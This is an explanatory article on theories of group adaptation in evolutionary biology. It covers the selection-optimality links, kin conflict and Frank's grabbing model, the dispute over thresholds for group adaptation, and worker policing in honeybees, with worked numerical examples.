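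In their proofs, Gardner and Grafen say only that the links are unproven in the general case. Okasha and Paternotte showed that at least one of links I, III and V must fail if members of the same group differ in fitness. Their argument relies on Grafen's practice of counting every conceivable gene. When group mates differ in fitness, selection within groups would always make some conceivable gene more common. If all the groups are equally fit, that gene's change in frequency contradicts link I or link III. If they are not, there is a conceivable gene whose change in frequency differs from the covariance that link V predicts.

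Some links may still hold in a given population, and selection may still favour traits that help the group. For such groups, Gardner and Grafen recommend treating social traits as adaptations of individuals.

### A better group that cannot get started

Under repression of competition, link IV fails because a group's phenotype depends on several members at once. For example, suppose the game changes so that help has no effect unless at least two members of a group cooperate, but each cooperator still gives up 1 unit. Groups divide their reproduction equally, and at first nobody cooperates, so everyone has a fitness of 2.

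A gene for cooperation now appears in one individual. That individual's group loses 1 unit and gains nothing, so every member expects 1.75 offspring and the gene dies out. Four cooperators in one group would each expect 3, but if individuals join groups at random, rare cooperators almost never meet. The population is stable at 2 offspring per individual when groups could reach 3, which contradicts link VI as well as link IV. Clonal groups don't have this problem, because a cooperator's group mates are all cooperators too.

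Another obstacle arises when the best group needs a mixture of genotypes. If the best group has two diggers and two guards, and each genotype can do only one of the jobs, no single genotype can produce that group, however its carriers are arranged.

Okasha and Paternotte reply that single organisms face a similar problem. A better body may need changes in several genes at once, each useless or harmful without the others. Grafen could still prove link IV for organisms because potential for positive selection, as the 2002 paper defined it, does not depend on how many mutations the better phenotype would need. If biologists can assume several simultaneous mutations in one body, they can also assume them across several members of a group. Okasha and Paternotte accept that this assumption may be less plausible for groups, but regard that as an empirical question. They conclude that link IV is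 in principle equally defensible for clonal groups and for groups with repressed competition.

Gardner later moved in the same direction. In *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, Twyman and Gardner (2025) extended the theory to insect colonies with permanent castes. Instead of introducing variant individuals into the population, they introduced whole variant groups, which could arrive fully formed, for example by migration. Selection would then favour a better group. Twyman and Gardner used this method to prove link IV for colonies, and suggested that it might also give full justification for groups with repressed competition.

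The objection about consistency is good because the 2009 proof required a genotype that could produce the better group, while the 2002 proof for organisms took the better phenotype as given. Groups with repressed competition satisfy link IV by the standard used for organisms, and link VI then follows.

A practical difficulty remains. In the changed game, suppose a group of four cooperators migrates into a large population of non-cooperators. They average 3 offspring each while everyone else averages 2, so the gene spreads, as link IV requires. But if their 12 offspring then join groups at random, nearly all will be the only cooperator in their group and average only 1.75 offspring, so the gene declines after one generation. For selection to keep improving groups of this kind, the offspring of a good group have to stay together, or something else has to reunite the right combination of members.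 Clonal groups meet this requirement automatically if each new group grows from a single founder. Sexual organisms have a milder form of the same problem, since mating breaks up favourable combinations of genes.

### A group adaptation is not the same as a group optimum

The clonal result shows that selection keeps pushing groups towards higher group fitness as long as suitable genetic variants are available. The links do not show that groups reach the best possible phenotype. Selection may have had too little time, or the variants may never appear.

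The optimum is only the best option in the strategy set. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, point out that Grafen's proofs assume nothing about how large this set is or how much its phenotypes differ, so the links between selection and optimality would hold even if development allowed only a few poor options. The same is true of the proofs for groups, so a group can be optimal in the model's sense and still function badly.

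For this reason Gardner and Grafen distinguish group adaptation from group optimality. A trait is a group adaptation if selection has shaped it according to the principle of maximizing group fitness, whether or not it has reached the maximum. Group optimality measures how close a group comes to the best possible fitness, whatever the cause. One measure of optimality, which the biologist Kevin Foster proposed in 2004, divides the group's fitness by that of an ideal group:

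optimality = W(π) / W(π*)

where π* is the best phenotype in the strategy set.

In the cooperation game, a higher score does not always go with group adaptation. In the original version, the group with three cooperators scores 2.75/3, or about 0.92, although selection is removing cooperation from the population. In a second version, the groups are clonal and selection has so far established only partial cooperation, where each member gives up 0.5 and produces 1. These groups average 2.5 and score about 0.83. Their cooperation is a group adaptation despite the lower score, because it spread by making groups more successful.

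As with Williams's deer, good performance alone does not show that a group is adapted. Gardner and Grafen leave open how to measure the degree of adaptation, for groups or for organisms.

### How far the theorem reaches

Gardner and Grafen expect some selection within groups in every species, just as some genes in every species break the rules of fair inheritance, so they do not claim that any real species meets their conditions exactly. They consider it reasonable to speak of group adaptation where selection within groups has a negligible effect on how traits evolve. They think this may be true of some species but is clearly not true of most. The glossary definition of group adaptation in Gardner (2017) requires within-group selection to be negligible rather than absent.

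They also present the model as an illustration of what a theory of group adaptation should look like, rather than as a general theory. In the model, individuals do not differ in sex or age at the point when they are counted, and groups cannot adjust their behaviour to circumstances. Grafen's work on single organisms shows how to add flexible behaviour. Differences in sex are harder to leave out, because the insect colonies that biologists most often call superorganisms have males and females with different patterns of inheritance.

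The theorem also does not rule out every other maximand. For single organisms, Okasha and Paternotte showed that any quantity satisfying link V can differ from fitness only by an added constant, which never changes which strategy is best. But for groups whose members differ and compete, Gardner and Grafen showed only that the group's own reproductive success does not guarantee the links. They hoped that someone might find a group version of inclusive fitness that would work more widely.

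## Why do partly related members pull a group away from its own optimum?

Partly related members pull a group away from its optimum because each can gain by taking a larger share of the group's resources, even when this reduces the total. Relatedness limits how much they take, since some of the loss falls on others who carry the same genes, but the incentive to take a larger share disappears completely only in a clone.

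### Two sisters in a nest

Suppose two full sisters share a nest and would each rear five young. Either can take food from the other, and she then rears two more young while her sister rears three fewer.

| | First sister's young | Second sister's young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither grabs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the first grabs | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Both grab | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Full sisters have a relatedness of 1/2, so grabbing changes the grabber's inclusive fitness by 2 − (1/2 × 3) = +0.5, whatever her sister does. Selection therefore favours grabbing in both, and the nest produces eight young instead of ten. If the sisters were genetically identical, grabbing would change inclusive fitness by 2 − 3 = −1, so neither would grab.

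The sisters also differ over which outcome is best. If each counts her sister's young as half her own, each does best when only she grabs, which is worth 7 + 1 = 8 to her. Instead both grab, which is worth 6 to each, less than the 7.5 they would get if neither did. Both sisters maximize inclusive fitness, but the result is not the best outcome for either of them or for the nest.

*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) defines conflict by this difference between optima. Conflict arises whenever a group is not fully clonal, because members are then more closely related to some of the group's potential offspring than to others. In a clonal group, each member is equally related to all the offspring, so only the total number matters.

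Members' interests can differ without causing a loss to the group. In a bee colony whose queen has mated with several males, each worker has both full sisters and half-sisters, and she would gain if her full sisters became the next queens. Bourke notes that workers cannot tell the two apart well enough to favor their full sisters, so the conflict remains potential.

### Frank's model of grabbing

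The American biologist Steven Frank devised a simple model of this tug-of-war, in which every member can compete with its group mates. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, presents it as a version of the tragedy of the commons, where herders who share a pasture ruin it by each grazing too many animals. The fitness of member j of group i is

wᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zᵢ) × (1 − zᵢ)

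Here zᵢⱼ is the member's own level of grabbing, and zᵢ is the average level in its group. The first factor is the member's share of the group's output, relative to an equal share. The second is the output itself, which falls as members put more effort into grabbing. If a group's average is 0.5, its output is also 0.5. A member that grabs at 0.6 gets 1.2 times an equal share of that output, so its fitness is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

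Parasites inside a host face the same trade-off. Those that multiply fastest outnumber the others, but fast growth can weaken the host they all depend on.

Relatedness, r, has a special meaning in this model. It is a member's relatedness to its whole group, including itself. It measures how much the group's average grabbing rises, on average, when a member's own grabbing is one unit higher. In a group of N members,

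r = 1/N + (N − 1)/N × relatedness between two different members

In a group of four strangers, r is 1/4, because each member makes up a quarter of the group. In a group of two full sisters, r is 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

To find the level of grabbing that selection favours, suppose everyone grabs at level z, and a rare gene makes its carriers grab slightly more, by a small amount d. The average in a carrier's group then rises by rd. This has two effects on the carrier's fitness:

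- **Its share rises.** Its own grabbing goes up by a fraction d/z and the group's average by rd/z, so its share grows by a fraction (1 − r)d/z.
- **The group's output falls.** It shrinks by a fraction rd/(1 − z).

More grabbing spreads if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that (1 − r)/z is greater than r/(1 − z). Less grabbing spreads if it is smaller. The two balance when (1 − r)(1 − z) = rz, which gives

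z* = 1 − r

This level is stable because selection favours more grabbing below it and less above it. The group's output there is 1 − z*, or r, while a group without competition would produce 1.

| Relatedness to the whole group, r | Example | Stable level of grabbing | Group output (best possible is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a very large group of strangers (r approaches 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | four strangers | 0.75 | 0.25 |
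| 0.5 | two strangers, or a very large group of full siblings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | two full siblings | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | a clone | 0 | 1 |

A direct calculation confirms the row for r = 0.5. If everyone grabs at 0.5, everyone's fitness is 0.5. A rare member that grabs at 0.6 is in a group that averages 0.55, so its fitness is (0.6/0.55) × 0.45, or about 0.491. One that grabs at 0.4 is in a group that averages 0.45, and its fitness is about 0.489. Both fall below 0.5, so neither can spread, even though a group whose members all grab at 0.5 produces only half of what it could.

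This is why selection does not maximize group fitness in the general case of the 2009 theorem. Selection takes groups of this kind to an output of 0.5, even if they start with hardly any grabbing, in which case they become steadily less productive. A biologist who assumed that selection maximizes group fitness would wrongly expect grabbing to decline until output reached 1.

### Why only a clone closes the gap

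Higher relatedness narrows the gap between a group's output and its best possible output, but any value below 1 leaves some advantage in grabbing. More intense competition between groups does not remove it either. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, adds a number s to the model, which measures how often groups compete with each other relative to competition among their members. The stable level of grabbing becomes

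z* = (1 − r) / (1 − r + rs)

If r is 0.5 and s is 1, the level is 0.5, as before. If groups compete ten times as often as members do, it drops to about 0.09. It reaches zero only if r is 1. There is a separate dispute about how small the gap must be before biologists can ignore it.

The same article connects the model to selection within and between groups. Relatedness here equals the share of the total variance in grabbing that lies between groups. When r is 0.75, three quarters of the variance is between groups and one quarter is within them. At the stable point, members then put three times as much effort into the group as into competing.

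### How good a group is and what selection is doing to it

The output column in the table is the ratio of actual to best possible group fitness, which Foster used in *Diminishing returns in social evolution* to measure how much damage competition does. In Frank's model this ratio equals r, and Foster showed that making competition more harmful does not change it. If grabbing becomes twice as harmful to the group, members grab half as much, and the total damage stays the same.

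The shape of the relationship matters more. In Frank's model each extra unit of grabbing costs the group the same amount. In many real groups, the first units of cooperation achieve a lot and later ones add little. One of Foster's examples replaces the output 1 − z with 1 − zᵏ, where k is 1 in Frank's model and larger values mean that returns diminish faster. Foster's equations then give

ratio at the stable point = rk / (1 − r + rk)

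For five strangers, r is 0.2. With k = 1, they put 80% of their effort into competing, and the group achieves 20% of its best output. With k = 10, they put about 88% into competing, yet the group achieves 71% of its best output because it needs little cooperation to do well.

Foster thinks diminishing returns are common in nature. Vampire bats that have fed will often regurgitate blood for roost mates that have not, and only about 18% of bats fail to feed on a given night. A full bat cannot use all its blood efficiently, so it gives up little by sharing, while a starving bat gains a lot from the first few mouthfuls. Foster's model predicts that sharing is nearly optimal once relatedness exceeds roughly 0.05, and the average measured between pairs of bats is 0.08 to 0.1. The model is deliberately simple and assumes, for example, that bats do not choose whom to feed. If returns increase, competition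 does more harm than in Frank's model.

Foster describes such high-performing groups as having group adaptations, whereas Gardner and Grafen treat the ratio only as a measure of optimality. A group can have the same ratio whether selection is improving it or has made it worse. A clone could have a ratio of 0.9 and still be rising toward 1 as selection spreads better variants. In Frank's model, a group with relatedness r = 0.9 could have fallen to the same ratio from 0.95, if its members once grabbed less.

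### How one conflict can spoil other traits

Frank's model has only one trait, but real groups have many, and their members share the same interests in most of them. Ants in a colony, for example, may have conflicting interests in how food is divided between male and female young, while all of them benefit from efficient foraging. Some biologists have therefore suggested treating the uncontested traits as belonging to a superorganism and leaving out the contested ones.

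Rautiala and Gardner (2023) argue in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* that this separation may not work. They start from a model by Ronald Fisher, in which an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. Mutations are random jumps, and a mutation spreads if it moves the organism closer to the best point. With a single best point, the organism gets steadily closer to it.

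Rautiala and Gardner assign a separate optimum to each of two parties that share control. Each mutation belongs to one party and spreads if it brings the group closer to that party's optimum, even if it takes the group further from the other's.

Suppose two parties disagree about one trait. The first party's optimum is 0 and the second's is 10. They agree that a second trait, such as nest temperature, should be at 0. The group is now at 1 on the contested trait and 0 on temperature, so it is 9 units from the second party's optimum. A mutation belonging to the second party then moves the contested trait to 9 and temperature to 6. This reduces the distance to √(1² + 6²), or about 6.1, so the mutation spreads. It brings the contested trait closer to the second party's optimum, but it also moves temperature away from the value both parties favour.

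Without conflict, later mutations would correct the temperature. Here the first party's mutations soon pull the contested trait back, often disturbing the temperature again, and the process never settles. Rautiala and Gardner report several consequences, mostly for the case where all mutations are equally likely:

- The contested trait often leaves the range between the two optima. From a value of 9, a mutation to −8 brings it closer to the first party's optimum of 0 and can spread. From −8, a mutation to 27 brings it closer to the second party's optimum of 10. In the long run the trait is at least as likely to be outside the range as inside it.
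- Each uncontested trait is off by an amount proportional to the distance between the two optima. The total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of traits, so complex groups suffer more.
- When the parties have equal power, both would do better in the long run by settling on the midpoint. With two or more traits, each would even do better by giving in completely. Selection does not favour giving in, because it makes a party worse off at the very next step.

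Scott and Queller (2019) had already shown in *Long‐term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model* that two parties can keep evolving without lasting gains, as each moves towards its own optimum and the other pulls it back. According to Rautiala and Gardner, that study kept the contested trait between the two optima, which hid much of the damage.

The spillover depends on mutations that affect several traits at once. If each mutation changes only one trait, which biologists call modularity, the uncontested traits reach their optimum and only the contested one keeps fluctuating. Rautiala and Gardner suggest that modularity may therefore have helped groups evolve into higher-level individuals.

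This mathematical result does not show how much real colonies lose. It also requires different mutations to serve different parties, as when some genes act in queens and others in workers. Frank's model does not meet this condition, because its members are interchangeable and selection pushes a gene for grabbing towards the same level, 1 − r, whoever carries it. So the result matters most for groups whose members have distinct roles.

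### Could a group maximize something else?

Such groups may still maximize something other than group fitness. For individuals, inclusive fitness replaced the number of offspring as the quantity being maximized. Gardner and Grafen propose looking for a similar replacement for group fitness, a possibility the biologist Richard Dawkins raised in 1982. They think this search should be a priority for anyone who wants to apply the idea of adaptation to groups.

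A group version of inclusive fitness would have to be a property of the group and satisfy the links between selection and optimality even when members compete. It should also match ordinary group fitness in clonal groups, where ordinary group fitness already works.

In Frank's model it is easy to find a quantity that meets part of this description:

z^(1 − r) × (1 − z)^r

This quantity is largest at z = 1 − r, the value to which selection takes the population. When r is 1 it reduces to 1 − z, the group's output. When r is 0 it reduces to z, so it depends only on how much members grab. Selection in this model therefore maximizes this quantity rather than group fitness. But the quantity mixes competitiveness with productivity, and it is hard to see why it should count as the group's goal. Lehmann and Rousset raised the same objection to a similar formula for individuals.

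It also fails when members of the same group differ. Suppose that in every group half the members grab at 0.4 and half at 0.6, so every group has an average of 0.5 and an output of 0.5. The members that grab more have a fitness of 0.6 and the others 0.4, so the gene for grabbing more rises from 50% to 60% in one generation. But Links I and III predict no change, because the groups are all alike and any group-level quantity has the same value in each.

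Every possible group maximand has this problem, because none can reflect a change that happens entirely within identical groups. If group mates differ in expected success, a group version of inclusive fitness therefore cannot satisfy the links for every conceivable gene. It would need an extra assumption about how genes are distributed within and between groups. Grafen made a comparable assumption for individuals when he assumed that relatives' genes differ from the population average in proportion to relatedness. It is an open question whether such an assumption could produce a useful maximand for groups.

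Nobody appears to have supplied such a quantity so far, although one may exist under another name. In the most recent extension of the theory, Twyman and Gardner still treat the colony's expected reproductive success as the quantity being maximized. They report that all six links would fail if workers could reproduce or if a colony had several reproducing queens, because selection within colonies would then return.

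## Does sameness of members matter, or equality of their prospects?

Under the 2009 theorem, clonal groups are the best case for group adaptation and repression of competition comes second, because link IV is harder to prove for repression. Okasha and Paternotte found another difference between the two conditions that can reverse this ranking, depending on which genes a biologist counts when deciding whether there is scope for selection.

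### Two readings of "no scope for selection"

There is no scope for selection when every gene's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next. On what Okasha and Paternotte call the "actual" reading, this condition applies only to gene variants that some member of the population now carries. On the "possible" reading, it also applies to every other imaginable variant, including neutral markers, which have no effect on their carriers.

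An imaginary marker can spread without doing anything, because its carriers may do well for other reasons. Suppose five animals have a fitness of 3 and five have a fitness of 1. A marker found only in the first five would rise from 50% of the population to 75%, since its carriers leave 15 of the 20 offspring. Mathematically, a marker is any assignment of numbers to individuals, so whenever two individuals differ in fitness, some marker correlates with the difference. The absence of scope therefore implies that everyone has the same expected fitness, as Grafen noted when he defined the term in 2002.

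Grafen used the possible reading for single organisms, because link V would otherwise fail in the population where only hybrids survive.

### A clone with unequal members

Gardner and Grafen proved the clonal case by noting that all members of a clone have the same p-score. This is true for every gene the members carry, but not for every imaginable marker.

Suppose that every group consists of four genetically identical members. In each group, two members receive more help and have an expected fitness of 4, while the other two have an expected fitness of 2. Every group averages 3, and no group could do better. No gene now present changes in frequency, so link I holds on the actual reading. But if only the two favoured members of each group carried a marker, it would rise from 50% to 67%. On the possible reading, there is therefore scope for selection even though every group is optimal, which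 contradicts link I. If groups could do better than 3, the same marker would contradict link III.

Clonality can only be a claim about the genes that are present, because the possible reading allows every assignment of numbers to individuals, and no group could be uniform for all such markers. A group can therefore still be a clone when only some of its members carry the marker.

A better objection is that clone mates do have equal expected fitness, since any of them might have received the extra help. Okasha and Paternotte reply that this depends on which chances the average covers. If it is still undecided who will be favoured when the biologist counts the members, each has an even chance of 4 or 2, so its expected fitness is 3, but if their positions are already fixed, their expected fitnesses differ. When expected fitnesses are equal, links I and III hold on the possible reading too,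 but because of that equality rather than the shared genes.

### Unequal groups in a population at rest

Groups with repressed competition have trouble on the actual reading instead. Okasha and Paternotte's example has asexual individuals of two types, A and B, living in groups of four. All members of a group have the same expected fitness, and mixed groups do best. These numbers fit the description:

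| Group | Number of groups | Fitness of each member | Type A offspring | Type B offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 25 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| AABB | 50 | 3 | 300 | 300 |
| BBBB | 25 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Half the parents and half the offspring are type A, so neither type changes in frequency, even though members of mixed groups are three times as fit as members of uniform groups. This holds only if the two kinds of uniform group are equally common. With 30 AAAA groups and 20 BBBB groups, type A would fall from 55% to 52.5%.

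Link V is the claim that there is scope for selection whenever groups differ in fitness. It fails on the actual reading, under which there is no scope for selection here, but holds on the possible reading, because a marker carried by everyone in the mixed groups and by nobody else would rise from 50% to 75%.

Okasha and Paternotte argue that clonal groups avoid this problem. If the only groups were AAAA and BBBB and one were fitter, its type would spread. They add that group fitness must depend only on the group's genes. Two groups of the same clone, one on rich ground and one on poor, can differ in fitness without any gene changing in frequency.

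The argument needs a further condition if individuals carry two copies of each gene, because every member of a clone can then be AB. Suppose AB clones are fitter than AA and BB clones, which are equally fit and equally common. A and B then both stay at 50% even though the groups differ in fitness, just as in the hybrid-only population, but with clones in place of organisms. So clonal groups pass link V on the actual reading only if some gene variant is more common in the fitter clones than in the others.

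The table gives the verdicts for links I to V. Its verdict on link IV for groups is based on the standard that Grafen used for organisms, as is Okasha and Paternotte's.

| | Actual reading | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Single organisms | link V can fail | all hold |
| Clonal groups | all hold, under the conditions above | links I and III fail unless members have equal expected fitness |
| Repression of competition | link V can fail | all hold |

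### Choosing a reading

Okasha and Paternotte do not say which reading is correct. The actual reading is more natural, since it concerns genes a biologist could find. They cite the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann, who argue that whether something is a unit of adaptation depends on the selection that actually occurs within it. But anyone who adopts the actual reading for groups should also adopt it for organisms, and organisms then fail link V in cases like the hybrid-only population.

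A referee suggested that link V could be kept without imaginary genes, because biologists rarely know that everyone in a population is identical at every other gene. For all they know, some real gene is changing in frequency. Okasha and Paternotte reject this because it would make scope for selection depend on what biologists know, when it should be a fact about the population.

Rewording link V works better. In their 2014 paper, Okasha and Paternotte point out that Grafen's later outline of the project drops the claim that differences in fitness create scope for selection. It keeps only the claim that each gene's change in frequency equals its covariance with fitness. The AABB population satisfies this version, because the covariance and the change are both zero. But this version weakens the connection between selection and design, since it allows a population to contain inferior groups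 or organisms without any gene changing in frequency.

Twyman and Gardner treat a similar case in the same way. In their model of insect colonies, workers' genes can make some colonies fitter than others, but a queen unrelated to the workers does not pass those genes on. They conclude that link V still holds, but "only trivially", because it correctly predicts no change.

Groups whose members have equal prospects therefore fail link V only under both the actual reading and the stronger wording of that link. Clonal groups with unequal members fail links I and III under the possible reading, however link V is worded.

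### Why equal prospects are necessary and sufficient

Okasha and Paternotte's main result is that, on the possible reading, all the links hold if and only if the members of each group have equal expected fitness. It makes no difference whether the members share the same genes.

Equal fitness among a group's members is sufficient for the links to hold, because it makes the within-group term of the Price equation zero for every marker, real or imaginary. The rest of the proof is the same as in the 2009 paper.

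For the other direction, suppose that fitness differs within at least one group, and that only individuals fitter than their own group's average carry a marker. Groups with unequal members contribute positively to the within-group term, because the marker goes with higher fitness there. The other groups contribute zero, because nobody in them carries it. The term is therefore positive, which contradicts link I or III if the groups are equally fit, and link V if they are not.

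A population of two groups shows how link V can fail. The members of one group have fitnesses of 4, 4, 2 and 2, and all four members of the other have a fitness of 1. The two individuals with a fitness of 4 carry the marker, so its frequency is 25%. They leave 8 of the 16 offspring, which raises the frequency to 50%. Link V uses only the group averages, 3 and 1, and predicts 37.5%.

The first group could be a clone, so if link V's prediction has to cover imaginary markers, the link also fails for clones with unequal members. In their summary, Okasha and Paternotte list link V as holding for clonal groups on the possible reading, but this is right only for the genes that the members carry.

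A particular gene can behave as the links predict even when group mates differ in fitness. It may be associated with high fitness in one group and low fitness in another, so that the two effects cancel. Equal fitness among group mates is necessary only because the possible reading requires every imaginable marker to behave as the links predict.

The proof also shows that links II and IV are redundant. Links I, III and V together imply equal fitness within groups, and equal fitness implies the other two links.

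### Identical fates and a common fate

Members of a group can have equal prospects even if they never interact, as in Okasha and Paternotte's example of aphids that live in clonal groups. Each aphid's fitness depends only on its own genes, and all the aphids in a group have the same genes, so they are equally fit. Every link holds on the possible reading, but no aphid does anything for its group. As with Williams's fast deer, some groups do better than others only because their members are better at looking after themselves.

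Okasha and Paternotte say that in such cases the links hold for the wrong reason. The aphids have identical fates, whereas members of a group with policing, or some other mechanism that equalizes their prospects, have a common fate. They argue that a trait counts as a group adaptation in Williams's sense only if the links hold for the right reason in the group that has it.

Telling the two apart requires separating the effect of an individual's own genes from the effect of its group's make-up. A statistical method called contextual analysis does this by fitting the equation

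wᵢⱼ = constant + β₁pᵢⱼ + β₂pᵢ + residual

Here wᵢⱼ is the fitness of member j of group i, pᵢⱼ is that member's p-score, and pᵢ is the group's average p-score. β₁ measures how much fitness changes with a member's own p-score when the group's average stays the same, and β₂ measures how much it changes with the group's average when the member's own p-score stays the same.

In a clone the two p-scores are always equal, so we cannot estimate β₁ and β₂ separately from the data. Okasha and Paternotte therefore propose a counterfactual test. For each gene that is uniform within every group, we imagine changing it in one or more members so that group mates differ, and work out the new fitnesses. If β₁ is then zero for all these genes, fitness depends only on the group, and the links held for the right reason.

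For example, suppose two species live in clonal groups of four. In the first, an aphid, a gene raises an individual's number of offspring from 4 to 6. In the second, a carrier of the gene also adds 6 offspring to its group's total and a non-carrier adds 4, but the group divides the total equally among its members.

| | Fitness in a group of carriers | Fitness in a group of non-carriers | One carrier loses the gene: its fitness | Fitness of its three mates |
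|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aphids that never interact | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Groups that share equally | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The first two columns of numbers are the same for both species, so observing intact clones would not distinguish them. After the change, the aphids fail the test, with β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0, and the groups that share pass it, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2.

A biologist could run the test with the within-group term of the Price equation instead of contextual analysis, because once a gene varies within groups, that term is zero exactly when β₁ is zero. The biologist must still consider some hypothetical change, because statistics from uniform groups cannot show what causes the members' equal fitness.

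However, the test is stricter than Williams's distinction. In the original cooperation game, each cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to produce 2 for its group. In a clone of four cooperators, each member has a fitness of 3. If one stops cooperating, it has 3.5 and the others have 2.5, so β₁ is −1 and the clone fails the test, as the aphids do. Yet cooperation spreads among clones only because it makes groups more successful, which is what Williams required of a group adaptation. The test detects whether something would keep members equal if their genes differed, and a clone can evolve traits for the group's benefit without any such mechanism. β₂ does distinguish the cooperators from the aphids, since it is 2 for the cooperators and 0 for the aphids.

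## How much selection within a group rules out group adaptation?

Biologists disagree about the threshold. Gardner and Grafen hold that a group can have adaptations of its own only if selection within it is absent or negligible. Sober and Wilson, in a 2011 reply, require only that selection between groups dominate. The two sides disagree partly about how to use the word "adaptation" and partly about how traits such as policing evolve.

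### Two thresholds

Sober and Wilson define their threshold using two optima. The group optimum is the frequency a trait would reach if selection acted only between groups, and the individual optimum is the frequency it would reach if selection acted only within them. In the cooperation game from the first section, the group optimum is 100% cooperators and the individual optimum is 0%. They count cooperation as a group adaptation if it spreads to everyone or nearly everyone, and selfishness as an individual adaptation if cooperation disappears. A population that settles around 50% cooperators is a compromise, and they leave open what to call it.

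The philosopher Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, restates this as a majority rule, under which selection between groups must supply more than half of the total force of selection. The majority rule is not quite equivalent to the original condition. When selection holds a trait at an intermediate level, selection within groups and selection between groups balance exactly, since otherwise the trait would still be changing. In the tug-of-war model, they balance whether groups produce a quarter or three quarters of their best output. Comparison with the group optimum distinguishes these cases, which the majority rule treats alike.

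The strict and lenient thresholds lead to different conclusions about the version of the cooperation game in which each cooperator gives up 1 unit to produce 6. The between-group term was +0.3125 and the within-group term −0.1875, so selection between groups supplies 62.5% of their combined magnitude. If individuals keep joining groups at random, cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates. It is then a group adaptation by Sober and Wilson's definition but not by Gardner and Grafen's, because selection within groups is more than half as strong as selection between them.

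### What the word is for

Gardner and Grafen use "adaptation" to name a purpose. In their view, an organism looks designed only because all its adaptations seem to serve the same end. Clarke's example is the white fur of polar bears, which keeps in body heat but evolved to do so only because this helped the bears' genes to spread. If the members of a group still compete, their traits serve different ends, so the group has no single purpose that "adaptation" could name.

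Sober and Wilson define adaptation by a trait's history, so a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because selection favoured it for doing that thing. This excludes incidental benefits such as the low losses of Williams's herd of fast deer. They derive from this definition what they call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. Selection at that level must also have caused the trait to evolve, so selfishness that spreads despite selection between groups is not a group adaptation.

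They object that the single purpose covers too much. Whatever the balance of selection within and between groups, individuals evolve as if to maximize inclusive fitness, so Gardner and Grafen can describe any social trait as an individual adaptation. That description doesn't distinguish a trait that spread by helping groups from one that spread by exploiting group mates. The critics are right that it leaves out this information, but the omission doesn't show that the description is false.

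### The charge of inconsistency

Sober and Wilson also argue that Gardner and Grafen's position contradicts Williams' Principle. They imagine a population in which every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of selfish individuals. Selection acts only between groups, and altruism spreads to everyone. Gardner and Grafen rightly call the result a group adaptation, but their framework also makes it an individual adaptation, even though there was no individual selection. The same problem arises when group mates differ in type but are equally fit.

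Clarke sets out the charge as four propositions:

1. Adaptation at a level implies selection at that level.
2. Adaptation at a level implies no selection at the level below.
3. Adaptation always occurs at the level of the individual organism.
4. Groups can have adaptations.

Suppose that some group has an adaptation, which is possible by proposition 4. By proposition 3, its members have adaptations too, so by proposition 1 selection acts on individuals. But by proposition 2, selection does not act on individuals if the group is adapted, so the four propositions cannot all be true.

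Clarke answers that "individual selection" has two senses. It can mean only selection within groups, or it can mean all selection acting on individuals, whichever groups they belong to. In the game with four cooperators in one group and four non-cooperators in the other, the cooperators' share rose from 0.50 to 0.60. Individual selection in the first sense is zero, because everyone is as fit as their group mates. In the second sense it is 0.1, because cooperators are fitter than non-cooperators across the whole population.

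The contradiction disappears if propositions 1 and 2 concern selection within groups while proposition 3 concerns total selection on individuals. Clarke admits that this is a radical reinterpretation, since Gardner and Grafen never say they use "adaptation" in two senses. The reinterpretation also makes proposition 3 much weaker. The carriers of any trait that selection spreads must be fitter on average, so Sober and Wilson could accept the proposition and still regard it as bookkeeping. Gardner and Grafen's position is therefore consistent, but their claim that individuals are always adapted cannot show that selection between groups was unimportant.

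### Can policing be a group adaptation?

Policing makes the prospects of group mates more equal, and equal prospects are one of the two conditions in the 2009 theorem. Gardner and Grafen argue that a group has no adaptations of its own until something has removed the competition within it, so they conclude that policing is a cause of group adaptation and cannot itself be a group adaptation. They explain policing in honeybees by the workers' interest in their own relatives, which may differ from the colony's interest.

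Sober and Wilson reply that selection can act between groups long before the groups are superorganisms. Suppose that punishing cheats benefits the whole group but leaves punishers less fit than group mates who let others do it. Punishing can then spread only if groups with more punishers out-reproduce the rest. If it becomes nearly universal in this way, it is a group adaptation.

Clarke finds both accounts coherent, because each follows from its own threshold. Gardner and Grafen's argument also applies only to the origin of policing. Once policing has made selection within colonies negligible, a later improvement, such as quicker detection of illicit eggs, could spread by raising the colony's output. Such an improvement would be a group adaptation even by the strict standard.

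Bourke describes a proposal by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma that colonies became superorganisms when their workers permanently lost the ability to mate, and that policing was a later refinement. Bourke himself argues that policing played a larger part, by keeping colonies stable and helping them become larger and more complex.

### Egg-eating in honeybees

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they have working ovaries. Unfertilized eggs develop into males in bees, ants and wasps, so a worker can have sons. Ratnieks and Visscher, in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), give a worker's relatedness to her own sons as 1/2 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, as 1/4. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. For n unrelated mates who father equal shares of the workers, it averages

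1/8 + 1/(4n)

A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the queen mated with one male, 0.25 if she mated with two and 0.15 if she mated with ten. Her relatedness to the queen's son is always 0.25. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so if a worker eats another worker's egg and the colony rears one of the queen's sons in its place, her inclusive fitness rises by at least 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. If the queen had mated only once, it would fall by 0.125.

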